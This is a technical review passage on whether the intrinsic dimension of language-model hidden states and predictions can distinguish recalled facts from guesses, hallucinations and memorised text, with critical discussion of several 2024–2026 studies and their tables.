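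This is consistent with LID detecting guesses but missing false associations, because the model has read misconceptions many times. But the test was not a close replication, since Cho and colleagues used only 20 neighbours and gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers instead of letting them write their own.

### The first effective peak

A probe for false answers usually works best somewhere in the middle of a network, but the best layer varies with the model and the questions. Wang and colleagues proposed a rule, the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension, for choosing a layer from the ID profile alone.

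They take the hidden state of each answer's last token and estimate one ID per layer with TwoNN, using the training and validation answers together. A peak is a layer whose ID is higher than that of the layers on either side. Starting from the input, they compare each peak with the next w layers, where w is fixed. They discard the peak if the ID rises at every step from the first of those layers to the last and ends up higher than the peak. They choose the earliest remaining peak, or the earliest peak of all if none remains.

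Take an invented network of 12 layers and a window of three:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 15 |

The profile has peaks at layers 2, 6 and 11. The three values after layer 2 are 7, 9 and 11. They rise steadily and end above 8, so the rule discards layer 2 as a bump in a longer rise. The values after layer 6 are 13, 12 and 10, so the rule keeps that peak and the probe goes there. Choosing the highest ID would have put the probe at layer 11, next to the output.

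A wider window discards fewer peaks, because the values after a peak have to climb without a break for longer before it is discarded. With a window of five, the values after layer 2 are 7, 9, 11, 14 and 13. The fall from 14 to 13 breaks the climb, so layer 2 is kept and becomes the chosen layer. Wang and colleagues used a window of seven for most models and three for the smallest, which has 16 layers. They found that the scores changed little over a wide range of windows, except on TriviaQA with shortened answers, where larger windows did visibly better.

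### How well the rule chooses

At each chosen layer, Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network (the probe) on 9,000 labelled answers per question set and tested it on thousands of others. The table gives the probe's average AUROC over the five sets when it reads the last token of the full answer.

| How the layer was chosen | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 |
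| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Highest ID | 0.684 | 0.807 |

Choosing by validation loss means training a probe at every layer and keeping the probe with the smallest error on 1,000 held-out answers. Curvature measures how sharply the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next.

Choosing the layer at the first effective peak clearly works better than choosing the layer with the highest ID. The advantage is greatest on HotpotQA, at 0.087 for Llama and 0.099 for Mistral. In some cases, such as Llama on CoQA, the two rules lead to equally good layers. On HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA, the highest ID often occurred very late in the network, where probes did worse.

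The peak rule's margin over validation loss is very narrow, at 0.0003 on Llama and 0.007 on Mistral. On TriviaQA, choosing by validation loss gave a much better layer for Llama, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.752. The differences were also small on the smaller models, where the peak rule led by 0.0006 on Llama 3.2 3B and trailed by 0.004 on Llama 3.2 1B. The peak rule is faster, since estimating the ID at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 took about 10 seconds and training all the probes took about 30. But saving 20 seconds matters little when the experimenter has already generated and labelled 10,000 answers.

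The rule did better on summaries, where the probe had to predict whether a model's summary was factually consistent with the source document. The labels came from an automatic checker.

| How the layer was chosen | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Highest ID | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.571 | 0.741 |

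These are averages over two sets, HaluEval and CNN/Daily Mail, and the first effective peak did best on both sets for both models. Its lead over validation loss on Mistral, 0.06, is large enough to take seriously, but the probe was still poor on Llama. The task also involves little or no recall, because the document contains everything needed to check a summary.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the early peak reflects abstract meaning, while the late one reflects surface details that return as the model prepares to produce the next word. Their evidence for this is thin. For each of eight tasks, they trained simple probes at the chosen layer of Llama 3.1 8B and at the three layers on each side. The chosen layer was best or tied for best on five tasks. On one task, spotting sentences in which a random word replaced a noun or verb, all seven layers scored between 0.817 and 0.825. Comparing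 the chosen layer with the one at the late peak would have tested the idea more directly. The late peak may also be an artefact, since Osman and colleagues found a pronounced one only at a particular level of variety in the final words.

The rule can also work when the best layer is not in the middle. In an image transformer, classification accuracy rose all the way to the last layer, while the ID rose until the second-to-last layer, which the rule selected with windows of two to five layers.

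### Finding a layer and separating the answers

The ID profile isn't used to decide which answers are false. It is calculated without labels and gives no score to individual answers. If someone shuffled the labels at random, the profile and the chosen layer would stay the same, but a probe trained at that layer would perform no better than chance.

First-sentence truncation gives experimental evidence for this distinction. Wang and colleagues introduced it to handle the extra text in Llama's answers. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then explained that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes. The hidden state at the end of such an answer has to reflect all of this. A short program therefore finds the first full stop that is not part of an abbreviation, a number or someone's initials, and the probe reads the hidden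 state at the end of that sentence.

With the layer chosen by the first effective peak, the probe's average AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.875 on Llama. On Mistral, which usually stops after one sentence anyway, it rose from 0.853 to 0.869. Yet the ID of the hidden states at the chosen layers hardly changed.

The distance between the groups did change. Wang and colleagues computed the Fisher separation, which divides the variance between true and false answers by the variance within each group. On Llama it rose from 0.0013 to 0.0185 for TriviaQA and from 0.0016 to 0.0340 for PsiLoQA. Even after this rise, the difference between the groups is tiny compared with the other variation among answers. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.921 on PsiLoQA, because training on labels lets it filter out variation unrelated to truth. A nearest-neighbour estimate cannot do this, because every kind of variation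 affects the distances it uses.

Wang and colleagues estimated the ID of all the answers pooled together, not of true and false answers separately. Truncation could therefore have lowered the ID of true answers and raised that of false ones, leaving the pooled value about the same. However, a large difference of that kind should have made LID a better detector, and LID gained only 0.054 on Llama.

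Cho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They averaged the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers separately, then classified each new answer by which average it was closer to. This gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91 on the nine models for which LID had given 0.51 to 0.58. The range rose to 0.78 to 0.94 when they first used the labels to reduce each hidden state to eight informative directions. Letting the two groups differ in shape as well as average added only about 0.01 on Qwen2-7B, the one model where they tried it. The hidden states of correct and incorrect answers thus differ mainly in where they lie. But the researchers compared shapes only in those eight directions, so they could have missed a difference in dimension elsewhere.

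None of these probes separates recall from guessing, because their labels record only whether an answer is correct. They also do not work better where the model has to rely on recall. With truncated answers and the layer at the first effective peak, the probe on Llama scored 0.829 on HotpotQA and 0.878 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.858, 0.890 and 0.921 on the three datasets that supply a passage.

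## Multiple-choice questions answered at chance and above it

Marking an answer correct or incorrect does not show whether it was a lucky guess. With multiple-choice questions, though, we know what accuracy to expect from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) list accuracy and an ID estimate for 19 models, about half of which do no better than chance on most tasks. If guessing changes ID, the estimates for these models should differ from those for the rest.

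Chance accuracy also gives a rough idea of how much a better model guesses. Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers and picks at random among m options for the rest. Its accuracy is then

a = s + (1 − s)/m

The best score in the study on science and technology questions with four options is 50.4%, from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Solving for s gives 0.34, so the model would know about a third of the answers and guess two thirds. A quarter of those guesses would be right, and they would make up about a third of all its correct answers. (The formula ignores partial knowledge, such as ruling out two options and guessing between the others.)

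### Models, questions and measurements

Joshi and colleagues tested the 19 models, which range from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 8B (2024), on ten sets of questions. Five sets have four options per question. Four of these come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and the fifth is AG News, in which models identify the topic of a news report. The other five sets have two options per question. Models classify film reviews as positive or negative in Rotten Tomatoes and SST2, judge whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA, and choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event in COPA and COLD.

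Every prompt gives a question and its lettered options, then ends with "Answer:". Joshi and colleagues take the vector at the last token, just before the model produces a letter. Because all the prompts end the same way, the estimates of intrinsic dimension cannot be affected by differences in the final words.

The paper measures intrinsic dimension twice in each layer, first at the output of the feed-forward part and then in the running hidden state after the layer adds that output to it. TwoNN, two versions of the MLE, and GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbours all gave similar trends, and the main results use GRIDE. Forty neighbours are about 5% of the 872 questions in SST2 but only 0.5% of the 7,600 in AG News, so comparing models on one dataset is safer than comparing datasets.

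### When the answer becomes readable

The ID of the feed-forward outputs rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The ID of the hidden states changed more smoothly. Joshi and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the answer appears. A model normally chooses its next token by normalising the last layer's hidden state and multiplying it by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens does the same with an earlier layer's hidden state. The accuracy at that layer is the share of questions for which the correct letter gets the top score.

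On COPA, the intrinsic dimension (ID) peaked sharply, and accuracy rose markedly as the ID fell. On the MMLU science questions, the ID curve was flatter, but accuracy still rose most steeply after the peak. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the hidden states become compressed just before the model's answer becomes fixed, though they stress that the evidence is correlational.

The peak in intrinsic dimension (ID) comes before the jump in accuracy, but this is fairly weak evidence that the two are linked. A peak in the middle of the network will precede the jump whenever the answer becomes readable in the later layers, even if they are unrelated. The evidence would be more convincing if models with later peaks also had later jumps. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, the accuracy of the larger Pythia models began to rise just after the ID reached a low point, so the order is not the same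 for every task.

The logit lens also tends to place a choice at too late a layer. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ran the same question twice, with the correct option at A in one run and at B in the other. They then copied the last token's hidden state at a single layer from the second run into the first. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, copying layer 24 changed the answer from A to B, but copying any earlier layer did not. The largest increases in the letter's score under the logit lens came later, at layers 26 and 29.

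Gupta, Yeung and colleagues avoid the plain logit lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) because earlier layers may encode information differently from the last one. They first pass each layer's hidden state through a translation that other researchers had trained for that layer. Joshi and colleagues used no such translation, so the position of their accuracy jump relative to the ID peak is uncertain by at least a few layers.

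They also report that the hump in ID appears only where accuracy rises well above the baseline, which would make it a promising sign of an informed choice. But in their appendix they describe a hump in all their experiments on these question sets, including those with low-performing models. Cheng and colleagues also found the hump in text without questions, using fragments of Wikipedia.

### Last-layer ID at chance and above it

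The intrinsic dimension (ID) of the last layer's feed-forward output gives the clearest comparison. On six of the question sets, the same nine models (the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, GPT-J and Phi 1) scored close to chance, and the same ten scored higher. The averages below are calculated from the values Joshi and colleagues publish for each model.

| Question set | Accuracy of the nine | Average ID of the nine | Accuracy of the ten | Average ID of the ten |
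|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU STEM | 21–28% | 16.7 | 29–50% | 15.4 |
| MMLU Humanities | 24–27% | 16.8 | 31–52% | 15.6 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 22–27% | 18.8 | 34–70% | 16.7 |
| MMLU Other | 24–27% | 18.4 | 35–68% | 17.0 |
| AG News | 23–29% | 21.1 | 33–82% | 18.7 |
| COPA | 48–51% | 17.2 | 57–85% | 21.0 |

The models near chance have a higher average ID on five of the sets, by one to two and a half dimensions. On COPA they have a lower one, by almost four. So there is no consistent direction, and individual models vary far more than the averages suggest:

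| Question set | Model | Accuracy | Last-layer ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | GPT-2 | 48.9% | 15.4 |
| COPA | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 84.8% | 15.4 |
| MMLU STEM | GPT-2 XL | 24.6% | 18.5 |
| MMLU STEM | Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 18.2 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Mistral 7B | 67.9% | 22.9 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69.8% | 13.6 |

On COPA, a model that answers at chance has the same intrinsic dimension (ID) as the most accurate model. On the social science questions, the two most accurate models have the highest and lowest ID of all 19 models.

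Comparing related models is fairer because they differ in fewer ways. Llama 2 13B scores 41.8% on MMLU STEM with an ID of 15.9, while Llama 2 7B scores 31.4% with an ID of 13.7. Instruction tuning barely changed Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the humanities questions, from 49.2% to 50.0%, but lowered its ID from 17.7 to 13.0. Size and tuning evidently affect the last-layer ID in ways largely unrelated to accuracy.

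Joshi and colleagues calculated correlations between accuracy and last-layer ID. Among six Llama models, all the correlations were negative, from −0.02 on MMLU Humanities to −0.72 on SST2. None was statistically significant at the 5% level, which with six models requires a correlation stronger than about ±0.81. They report that the correlation disappeared when they repeated the calculation for all models above the baseline.

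Their own figures only partly support this. The correlation is close to zero on COPA and weak on the four MMLU sets, where it ranges from −0.09 to 0.25. But it is still strong on SST2 (−0.66), COLD (−0.75) and Rotten Tomatoes (−0.81). None of these three sets mainly tests stored facts. A model can judge a film review from its words, and COLD is about everyday activities such as grocery shopping. MMLU relies most on recalled facts, and there the ID of the better models is almost unrelated to their accuracy.

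### Chance accuracy without random guessing

Some models that score near chance do not seem to be guessing at random. On the 3,018 questions of MMLU STEM, GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-Neo 125M scored 21.4%, 21.6% and 21.4%. A random guesser would score between about 23.5% and 26.5% in 95% of attempts. Most likely, all three models nearly always give the same letter, which is correct for about 21% of the questions. Joshi and colleagues say they shuffled the options to cancel out such preferences, but the shuffling does not seem to have fully worked.

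CoLA shows the same thing more clearly. About 70% of its sentences are grammatical, so a model can score about 70% by always answering "Acceptable", and Joshi and colleagues use that figure as the baseline instead of 50%. The same three models scored about 31%, as a model would by always answering "Unacceptable". None of the 19 models beat the baseline. Yet their IDs on CoLA range from 11.2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct to 19.4 for Mistral 7B, even though these two models' accuracies are within about one point of each other.

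Other studies have observed this kind of fixed answer directly. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) reports that 11 of 13 models kept choosing "A" even when the options were shuffled. In *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, the bias towards one letter was largest in models that scored at chance and in models without instruction tuning.

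A fixed answer is still a guess in the sense used here, since it involves no stored link between the question and the option. But a model that always answers "A" doesn't have to represent a different choice for each question, whereas a person guessing at random makes a new choice each time. The two kinds of guessing could easily affect the ID differently.

A model can also score at chance on facts it can recall. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models a statement such as "Corn is yellow" and asked for the colour of corn. Every model could produce the word "yellow", but some did badly when they had to give the option's letter instead. On a real exam question, such a model might recall the answer and then fail to match it to its letter. The nine models near chance could therefore be recalling some answers, and the ten better ones are certainly guessing many of theirs.

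### Compression towards a few letters

The fall in ID after the peak may come from the format of the questions. A model has to output one of four letters whether it recalls the answer or guesses, and most details of the question no longer matter. Guessing could therefore compress the hidden states as much as recall does.

Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they tracked the four answer letters through the layers on MMLU, the letters rose to the top of the model's ranking within roughly the first half of the network, and the model then switched between them before settling on one. When they copied hidden states from a sentiment task into an MMLU question, the model still answered with a letter if the states came from early layers, but with "positive" or "negative" if they came from later layers. The pattern was similar in the other models they studied, including GPT-2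 XL, which is at chance on MMLU in the tables of Joshi and colleagues. A model can evidently narrow its output to the available options without knowing which one is right.

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) connects the answer letters to ID more directly. Doimo and colleagues applied GRIDE to the hidden states of 9,181 MMLU questions. In Llama 3 8B, the ID rose from 2.5 after the first attention step to about 14 near layer 16, then dropped sharply over the next three layers. In the late layers, the ID was lower in versions of the models whose hidden states clustered more clearly by answer letter. They explain that a model needs fewer features once it starts to encode the letter it will give, though that letter may be wrong.

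The peak itself is no better as a sign of knowledge. Llama 2 7B had no ID peak in this study, although its accuracy of 38.9% is well above chance. Further training on MMLU questions raised the peak of Llama 3 8B from 14 to 21, but accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 65.6%.

Compression towards the letters is also far from complete. The probabilities of four options add up to 1, so three numbers are enough to describe any choice among them. The last-layer IDs on MMLU are between about 13 and 23. Most of the variation that the estimator picks up must therefore come from something other than the choice, such as the subject of the question or its wording. (The published values also describe the last layer's addition to the hidden state, not the complete hidden state from which the model reads off its answer.)

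### Separating the questions within one model

Accuracy and across-prompt ID are both calculated over a whole set of questions. As with the image classifiers, these experiments compare whole models, and none of them estimates ID separately for recalled and guessed answers in a single model.

Multiple-choice questions would make it fairly easy to separate recall from guessing. Wiegreffe and colleagues put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn, to measure accuracy without rewarding a preference for one letter. An experimenter could use the same four versions to sort the questions into two groups. A model that guesses at random would get all four versions right on about one question in 256, and a model that always picks "A" would get exactly one version of each question right. One group would contain the questions the model answers correctly in all four versions, and the other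 would contain those on which its choice changes with the order. The groups should be the same size and have the same mix of answer letters, since the letters affect the late layers.

Bhatt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a related design in *From Representation to Choice*, where a model answers the same MMLU questions in several languages. If the model knows an answer in one language and guesses in another, recall and guessing can be compared on the same question. But the difference in language would be a confound, so changing the order of the options seems the better test.

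Even then, answering correctly in all four positions would not prove that the model recalled the answer. It might work the answer out or rule out three implausible options, and either is possible with a question about the greenhouse effect on Mars. Both would be less likely to work on short factual questions with equally plausible options, such as four cities for a birthplace.

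## Recalled names and memorised text: two studies with opposite results

Two studies from 2025 examine recall more directly than the multiple-choice experiments do, with opposite results. In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) report a higher dimension for models that recalled the names of obscure scholars than for models that got the names wrong. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) reports that models memorise a text more readily when its intrinsic dimension (ID) is low. These results can both be right because the studies computed dimension from different vectors, and the first compared models while the second compared texts.

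### The dimension of a model's predictions

Du and Tanaka-Ishii measure dimension along a single text. At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The logarithms of these probabilities form a vector, which has 151,643 coordinates in Qwen2.5-7B, and a text of 20,000 tokens supplies 20,000 such vectors. Let S(ε) be the share of all pairs of vectors that lie within a distance ε of each other. The correlation dimension is the exponent d in

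S(ε) ∝ ε^d

as ε becomes small. If doubling ε gives 64 times as many close pairs, d is 6, since 2^6 = 64. The definition resembles that of the pointwise dimension, but it counts close pairs over the whole text instead of the neighbours of one point.

Two positions in a text are close when the model predicts nearly the same continuation at both. Du and Tanaka-Ishii call these pairs "textual skips", because cutting the text between them would hardly change the model's predictions. In well-trained models, the dimension averaged about 6.5 for 60 long encyclopedia articles. It was about 5 for program code, usually above 10 for text with its words shuffled, and about 2 for short repeated patterns.

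A model computes these probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, so the correlation dimension describes only the end of the network and gives no ID profile. The logarithms also give unlikely tokens a large influence. A fall in probability from 10^−9 to 10^−12 changes the vector as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.0005, although only the second noticeably affects the model's output.

The choice of distance also matters. Du and Tanaka-Ishii's *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold* (2024) argues for a statistical distance between probability distributions, but their 2025 study uses the straight-line distance between log-probability vectors. *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes correlation dimensions from hidden states and finds that the values depend on the distance used, so it treats them as indicators rather than precise dimensions.

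### The names of process theists

The recall test uses the article *Process Theism* from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which covers the view that God is in some respects temporal and that events in the world affect God. One sentence lists 45 people who have written books defending this view, many of them obscure. Du and Tanaka-Ishii gave seven models the first 19 names and had them continue the list. Separately, they computed the correlation dimension of the article's first 20,000 tokens as each model processed them. The last column below gives the number of correct names in each model's published output.

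| Model | Average dimension, 60 articles | Dimension, process theism | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.88 | 3.32 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.27 | 3.56 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.32 | 4.42 | 2 of 9 |
| Falcon3-1B | 6.03 | 3.28 | 0 of 10 |
| Falcon3-3B | 6.11 | 3.14 | 0 of 16 |
| Falcon3-7B | 6.55 | 6.68 | 3 of 7 |
| Falcon3-10B | 6.56 | 8.49 | 5 of 9 |

Du and Tanaka-Ishii classify the two largest Falcon3 models as recalling the names and the other five models as hallucinating. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, has a dimension of only 4.42. They suggest that a model must use long-range connections to recall the names, which raises the dimension, whereas a hallucinating model mostly imitates the format of a list.

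A rough calculation shows how imitation could lower the dimension. For a text of 20,000 tokens, Du and Tanaka-Ishii fit the slope to about the 10,000 closest pairs out of 200 million. A model that does not know the scholars may predict much the same thing at the start of every name, another common first name. Suppose that without these positions, 100 pairs lie within a distance of 100 and 6,400 within a distance of 200, which gives a dimension of 6. The 45 names add 45 nearly identical positions, which form 990 very close pairs. These raise the counts to 1,090 and 7,390 and lower the dimension to 2.8, so a single sentence could reduce the value for the whole article.

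But other formulaic passages could do the same. The article has many references such as "(Hartshorne 1970, 135)", and Du and Tanaka-Ishii do not show which passages the closest pairs come from. Recomputing the dimension without the list would show whether the names are the cause.

The table also only weakly supports the idea that recall raises the dimension. Falcon3-7B's value for process theism is close to its average for all 60 articles, and only Falcon3-10B is well above its own average. More consistently, the five models that did badly on the names had an unusually low dimension.

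The difference between recall and hallucination is also small here. Qwen2.5-32B produced two correct names out of nine, and Falcon3-7B three out of seven. Du and Tanaka-Ishii discount Qwen's two, David Ray Griffin and Roland Faber, as better known than the others, but both are also among Falcon's three. Both models' output was partly random, so a second run could have put Qwen2.5-32B ahead. Some of the wrong names also belong to real people, including C. S. Lewis and Charles Hartshorne, a founder of process theism whom the prompt mentions, although Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that the wrong names are inventions.

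The models' dimensions differ more on this article than on any other of the 60. It has the second-lowest dimension in Qwen2.5-32B and the second-highest in Falcon3-10B. Such an extreme case is worth investigating, but an explanation that fits it needs testing on other articles. For instance, the article on the prisoner's dilemma has the lowest dimension in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Falcon3-10B, but Du and Tanaka-Ishii did not test what the models could recall about it.

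The two successes are not independent either. According to Hugging Face's *Falcon3* documentation, the developers built the 10-billion-parameter model by duplicating layers of the 7-billion-parameter one and training it further. Much of what the two models learned therefore comes from the same training run.

Another experiment by Du and Tanaka-Ishii shows that a high dimension does not require recall. They had models continue a list of random first names beginning "Quinlan, Anthony, Henry". No particular continuation is correct, so there is nothing to recall. When the models wrote half of a 1,024-token list, the average dimension was 8.89 for both Yi1.5-34B and InternLM2.5-20B, but only 3.54 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. These texts are much shorter than the encyclopedia article, so the values are not strictly comparable. The low values came from models that tended to fall into repetition or incoherence,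 which is a different failure from not knowing a fact.

The same researchers have since concentrated on repetition. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026), they use correlation dimension to detect when a model is stuck in a loop, and they tell the language models that rate its text to ignore factual accuracy. They also report that the range of distances in their 2025 study made the estimate very sensitive to small changes as the text grew, so they switch to larger distances. Recomputing the process-theism values over several ranges would show whether the gap between the models depends on the range.

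A more convincing test would use many lists of obscure names, chosen beforehand, and a second version of each list with invented names. No model can recall an invented name, so if recall raised the dimension in the Falcon3 models, the dimension should be lower for the invented names. The test should also compare the dimension with the probability each model assigns to the real names. A model that has stored them should assign them a higher probability, which is a much simpler sign of recall.

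### Memorised text in GPT-Neo

Arnold studied verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a passage word for word. The sample consists of 1,000 sequences from the Pile, the training data for the GPT-Neo models in the study. Every sequence is 150 tokens long, so differences in length cannot affect the comparison. Arnold gave the beginning of each sequence to four models, with about 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. A sequence counted as memorised if the model reproduced the rest exactly when choosing the most likely token at each step.

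Models memorise a text more often when it occurs many times in their training data. Arnold therefore divided the sequences into three bands by their number of exact copies and looked at the effect of ID within each band:

| Copies in the Pile | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | High-ID text memorised less | High-ID text memorised less |
| 10 to 99 | High-ID text memorised slightly more | High-ID text memorised less, but with a weaker effect |
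| 100 to 999 | Almost no effect of ID | Almost no effect of ID |

Arnold suggests that smaller models memorise complex text because they lack the capacity to compress it, and that after hundreds of copies, repetition matters far more than complexity. The reversal in the smaller models deserves some caution. Arnold averaged the results within 25 groups of similar ID. If the three bands are equal in size, each group has only about 13 sequences, so one more memorised sequence would raise a group's rate by almost 8 percentage points.

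The IDs are within-text estimates, but Arnold computed them by applying TwoNN to token vectors from BERT, an older language model, rather than GPT-Neo. A sequence therefore has the same ID whichever GPT-Neo model is tested, even if the largest can complete it and the smallest cannot. The experiment shows which texts are easier to memorise, not what happens inside a model when it recalls one.

Arnold's two published examples of low-ID and high-ID text are a passage from a website's privacy policy (2.08) and a description of hippos, crocodiles and a lakeside town (9.07). Websites often copy privacy policies from one another with small changes. Arnold counted only exact copies, so a policy in the lowest band could have many near-copies in the training data. Near-copies should matter most when exact copies are few, which is where low-ID text had the clearest advantage. That advantage may therefore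 come partly from extra exposure to near-copies.

A model may also complete a passage from a privacy policy without having stored it, because the wording is formulaic. Its output would match the original exactly but would be closer to a good guess from a general rule than to recall. Comparing the model with one trained without the passage would distinguish such a guess from recall. Arnold notes that other researchers have defined memorisation in this "counterfactual" way, but the study requires only an exact match.

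Repetitive wording could explain why some texts have both a low ID and a high rate of memorisation. Pedashenko and colleagues found that within-text ID is lower when sentences share more of their words. ID also changed little when they destroyed a text's meaning but kept its pattern of repetition. These findings may apply only partly to Arnold's estimates, because TwoNN was not their main estimator and agreed least with the other three they compared. They also excluded texts shorter than 150 tokens because the estimates were too unstable, and Arnold's sequences are at that limit.

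*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model may reproduce its training data. The model may have learned fewer directions of variation around a data point than exist there, which is a form of overfitting. Or the data may vary in few directions around that point, so that even an accurate model can produce little else. Telling these apart requires knowing the dimension of both the model's distribution and the data. Arnold's estimates do not cover the model that does the memorising, so they cannot detect the overfitting.

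### Why the results can differ in sign

In a third comparison, from the LID study by Yin and colleagues, true answers tended to have a lower dimension than false ones, at least in Llama 2.

| Study | What the points are | Source of the vectors | What differs | Lower dimension goes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Tanaka-Ishii | Positions in one article | Predictions of the model tested | The model | Wrong names |
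| Arnold | Tokens of one sequence | BERT | The text | Memorised text, if it has few copies |
| Yin and colleagues | The final tokens of many answers | Hidden states of the model tested | The answer | True answers |

Du and Tanaka-Ishii measure a model reading a text, Arnold measures the text itself, and Yin and colleagues measure one answer's position among many others. None of these quantities determines another. For example, a model's predictions could vary widely as it reads a list of names it knows, even if its true answers to separate questions lie close together.

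Repetition could account for both 2025 results. Repetitive text is easy to memorise, which would explain why a low ID is associated with memorisation. A model that makes the same prediction at the start of every name in a list probably does not know the names, which would explain why a low correlation dimension is associated with hallucination.

The studies also test different kinds of recall. Falcon3-10B named five of the scholars out of order, which requires a stored link between process theism and certain people. GPT-Neo had to reproduce an exact sequence of words.

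Estimating the ID of a text inside the model under test would come closer to combining the two approaches. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* does this and finds that ID correlates with surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the actual next tokens a lower probability. Memorised text has low surprisal, so this suggests that its ID is also low, in agreement with Arnold. But Pedashenko and colleagues, using other models, found that ID was essentially uncorrelated with a measure similar to surprisal after they controlled for text length.

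Even a single measure could give both signs. Suppose that ten models read a privacy policy and a list of scholars, with these invented results:

| Text | Models that recall it | Their dimension | Models that do not | Their dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| List of scholars | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

For each text, the models that recall it have a higher dimension than those that don't, as Du and Tanaka-Ishii found. When the two texts are pooled, the average dimension is 4.4 for the ten cases of recall and 4.8 for the ten failures. The order reverses because the text that most models can recall has a low dimension in every model.

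These studies therefore do not support a general rule that recall has either low or high intrinsic dimension. The direction of the difference can depend on whether the comparison is between models, texts or answers, and a test of recall that compares one of these has to keep the other two as similar as possible.

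## Hidden states that separate recall from guessing but not truth from error

Cheang and colleagues found that hidden states separate correct answers from guesses much better than from errors that follow a misleading association. The study did not estimate ID, but its results suggest that if an ID signal reflects recall, it could detect guesses better than it detects these errors.

### How masking the name sorts the errors

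Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, using 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database. They left out questions about details such as country of citizenship, because a model can often guess the answer from the person's name.

An answer that matches the database counts as correct. Wrong answers are either associated errors, such as Chicago for Barack Obama's birthplace, or unassociated errors, such as Portland for Brenda Johnston's.

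To assign wrong answers to these classes, the researchers rely on an account of recall from earlier work. Early layers gather what the model knows about Obama at the tokens of his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues block the attention to the name and compare the model's next-token probabilities without the block, P, and with it, Q. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

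JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and at most 1 with logarithms to base 2. Suppose that blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.40. If blocking Johnston's name lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.05 to 0.04, the divergence is below 0.001.

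A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

This threshold is so strict that it would classify some correct answers as unassociated, since some must fall below the average for correct answers. The unassociated class may therefore include errors that depend moderately on the name.

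The associated class may also include some guesses. A model that has stored nothing about a woman with an Italian name might guess an Italian name for her father, and masking her name would change that answer a great deal. Saynova and colleagues would call this kind of guess a heuristic. The masking test measures how much the answer depends on the name, which is close to recall but not the same.

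### Which results are circular

Blocking attention to the name affects associated errors about as strongly as correct answers, and unassociated errors much less, but the labels guarantee this because Cheang and colleagues used that effect to define the classes. They acknowledge the problem and, as independent support, report that corrupting the hidden states of either the name or the last token also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, and weaker effects on unassociated ones. Corrupting the name is not a fully independent test, because if an answer depends on information that attention carries from the name, corrupting the name should change the answer too.

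Popularity is better evidence because it comes from outside the model. Cheang and colleagues measured it by monthly Wikipedia page views and divided the subjects into three bins. For Llama, the lowest and highest bins looked like this:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

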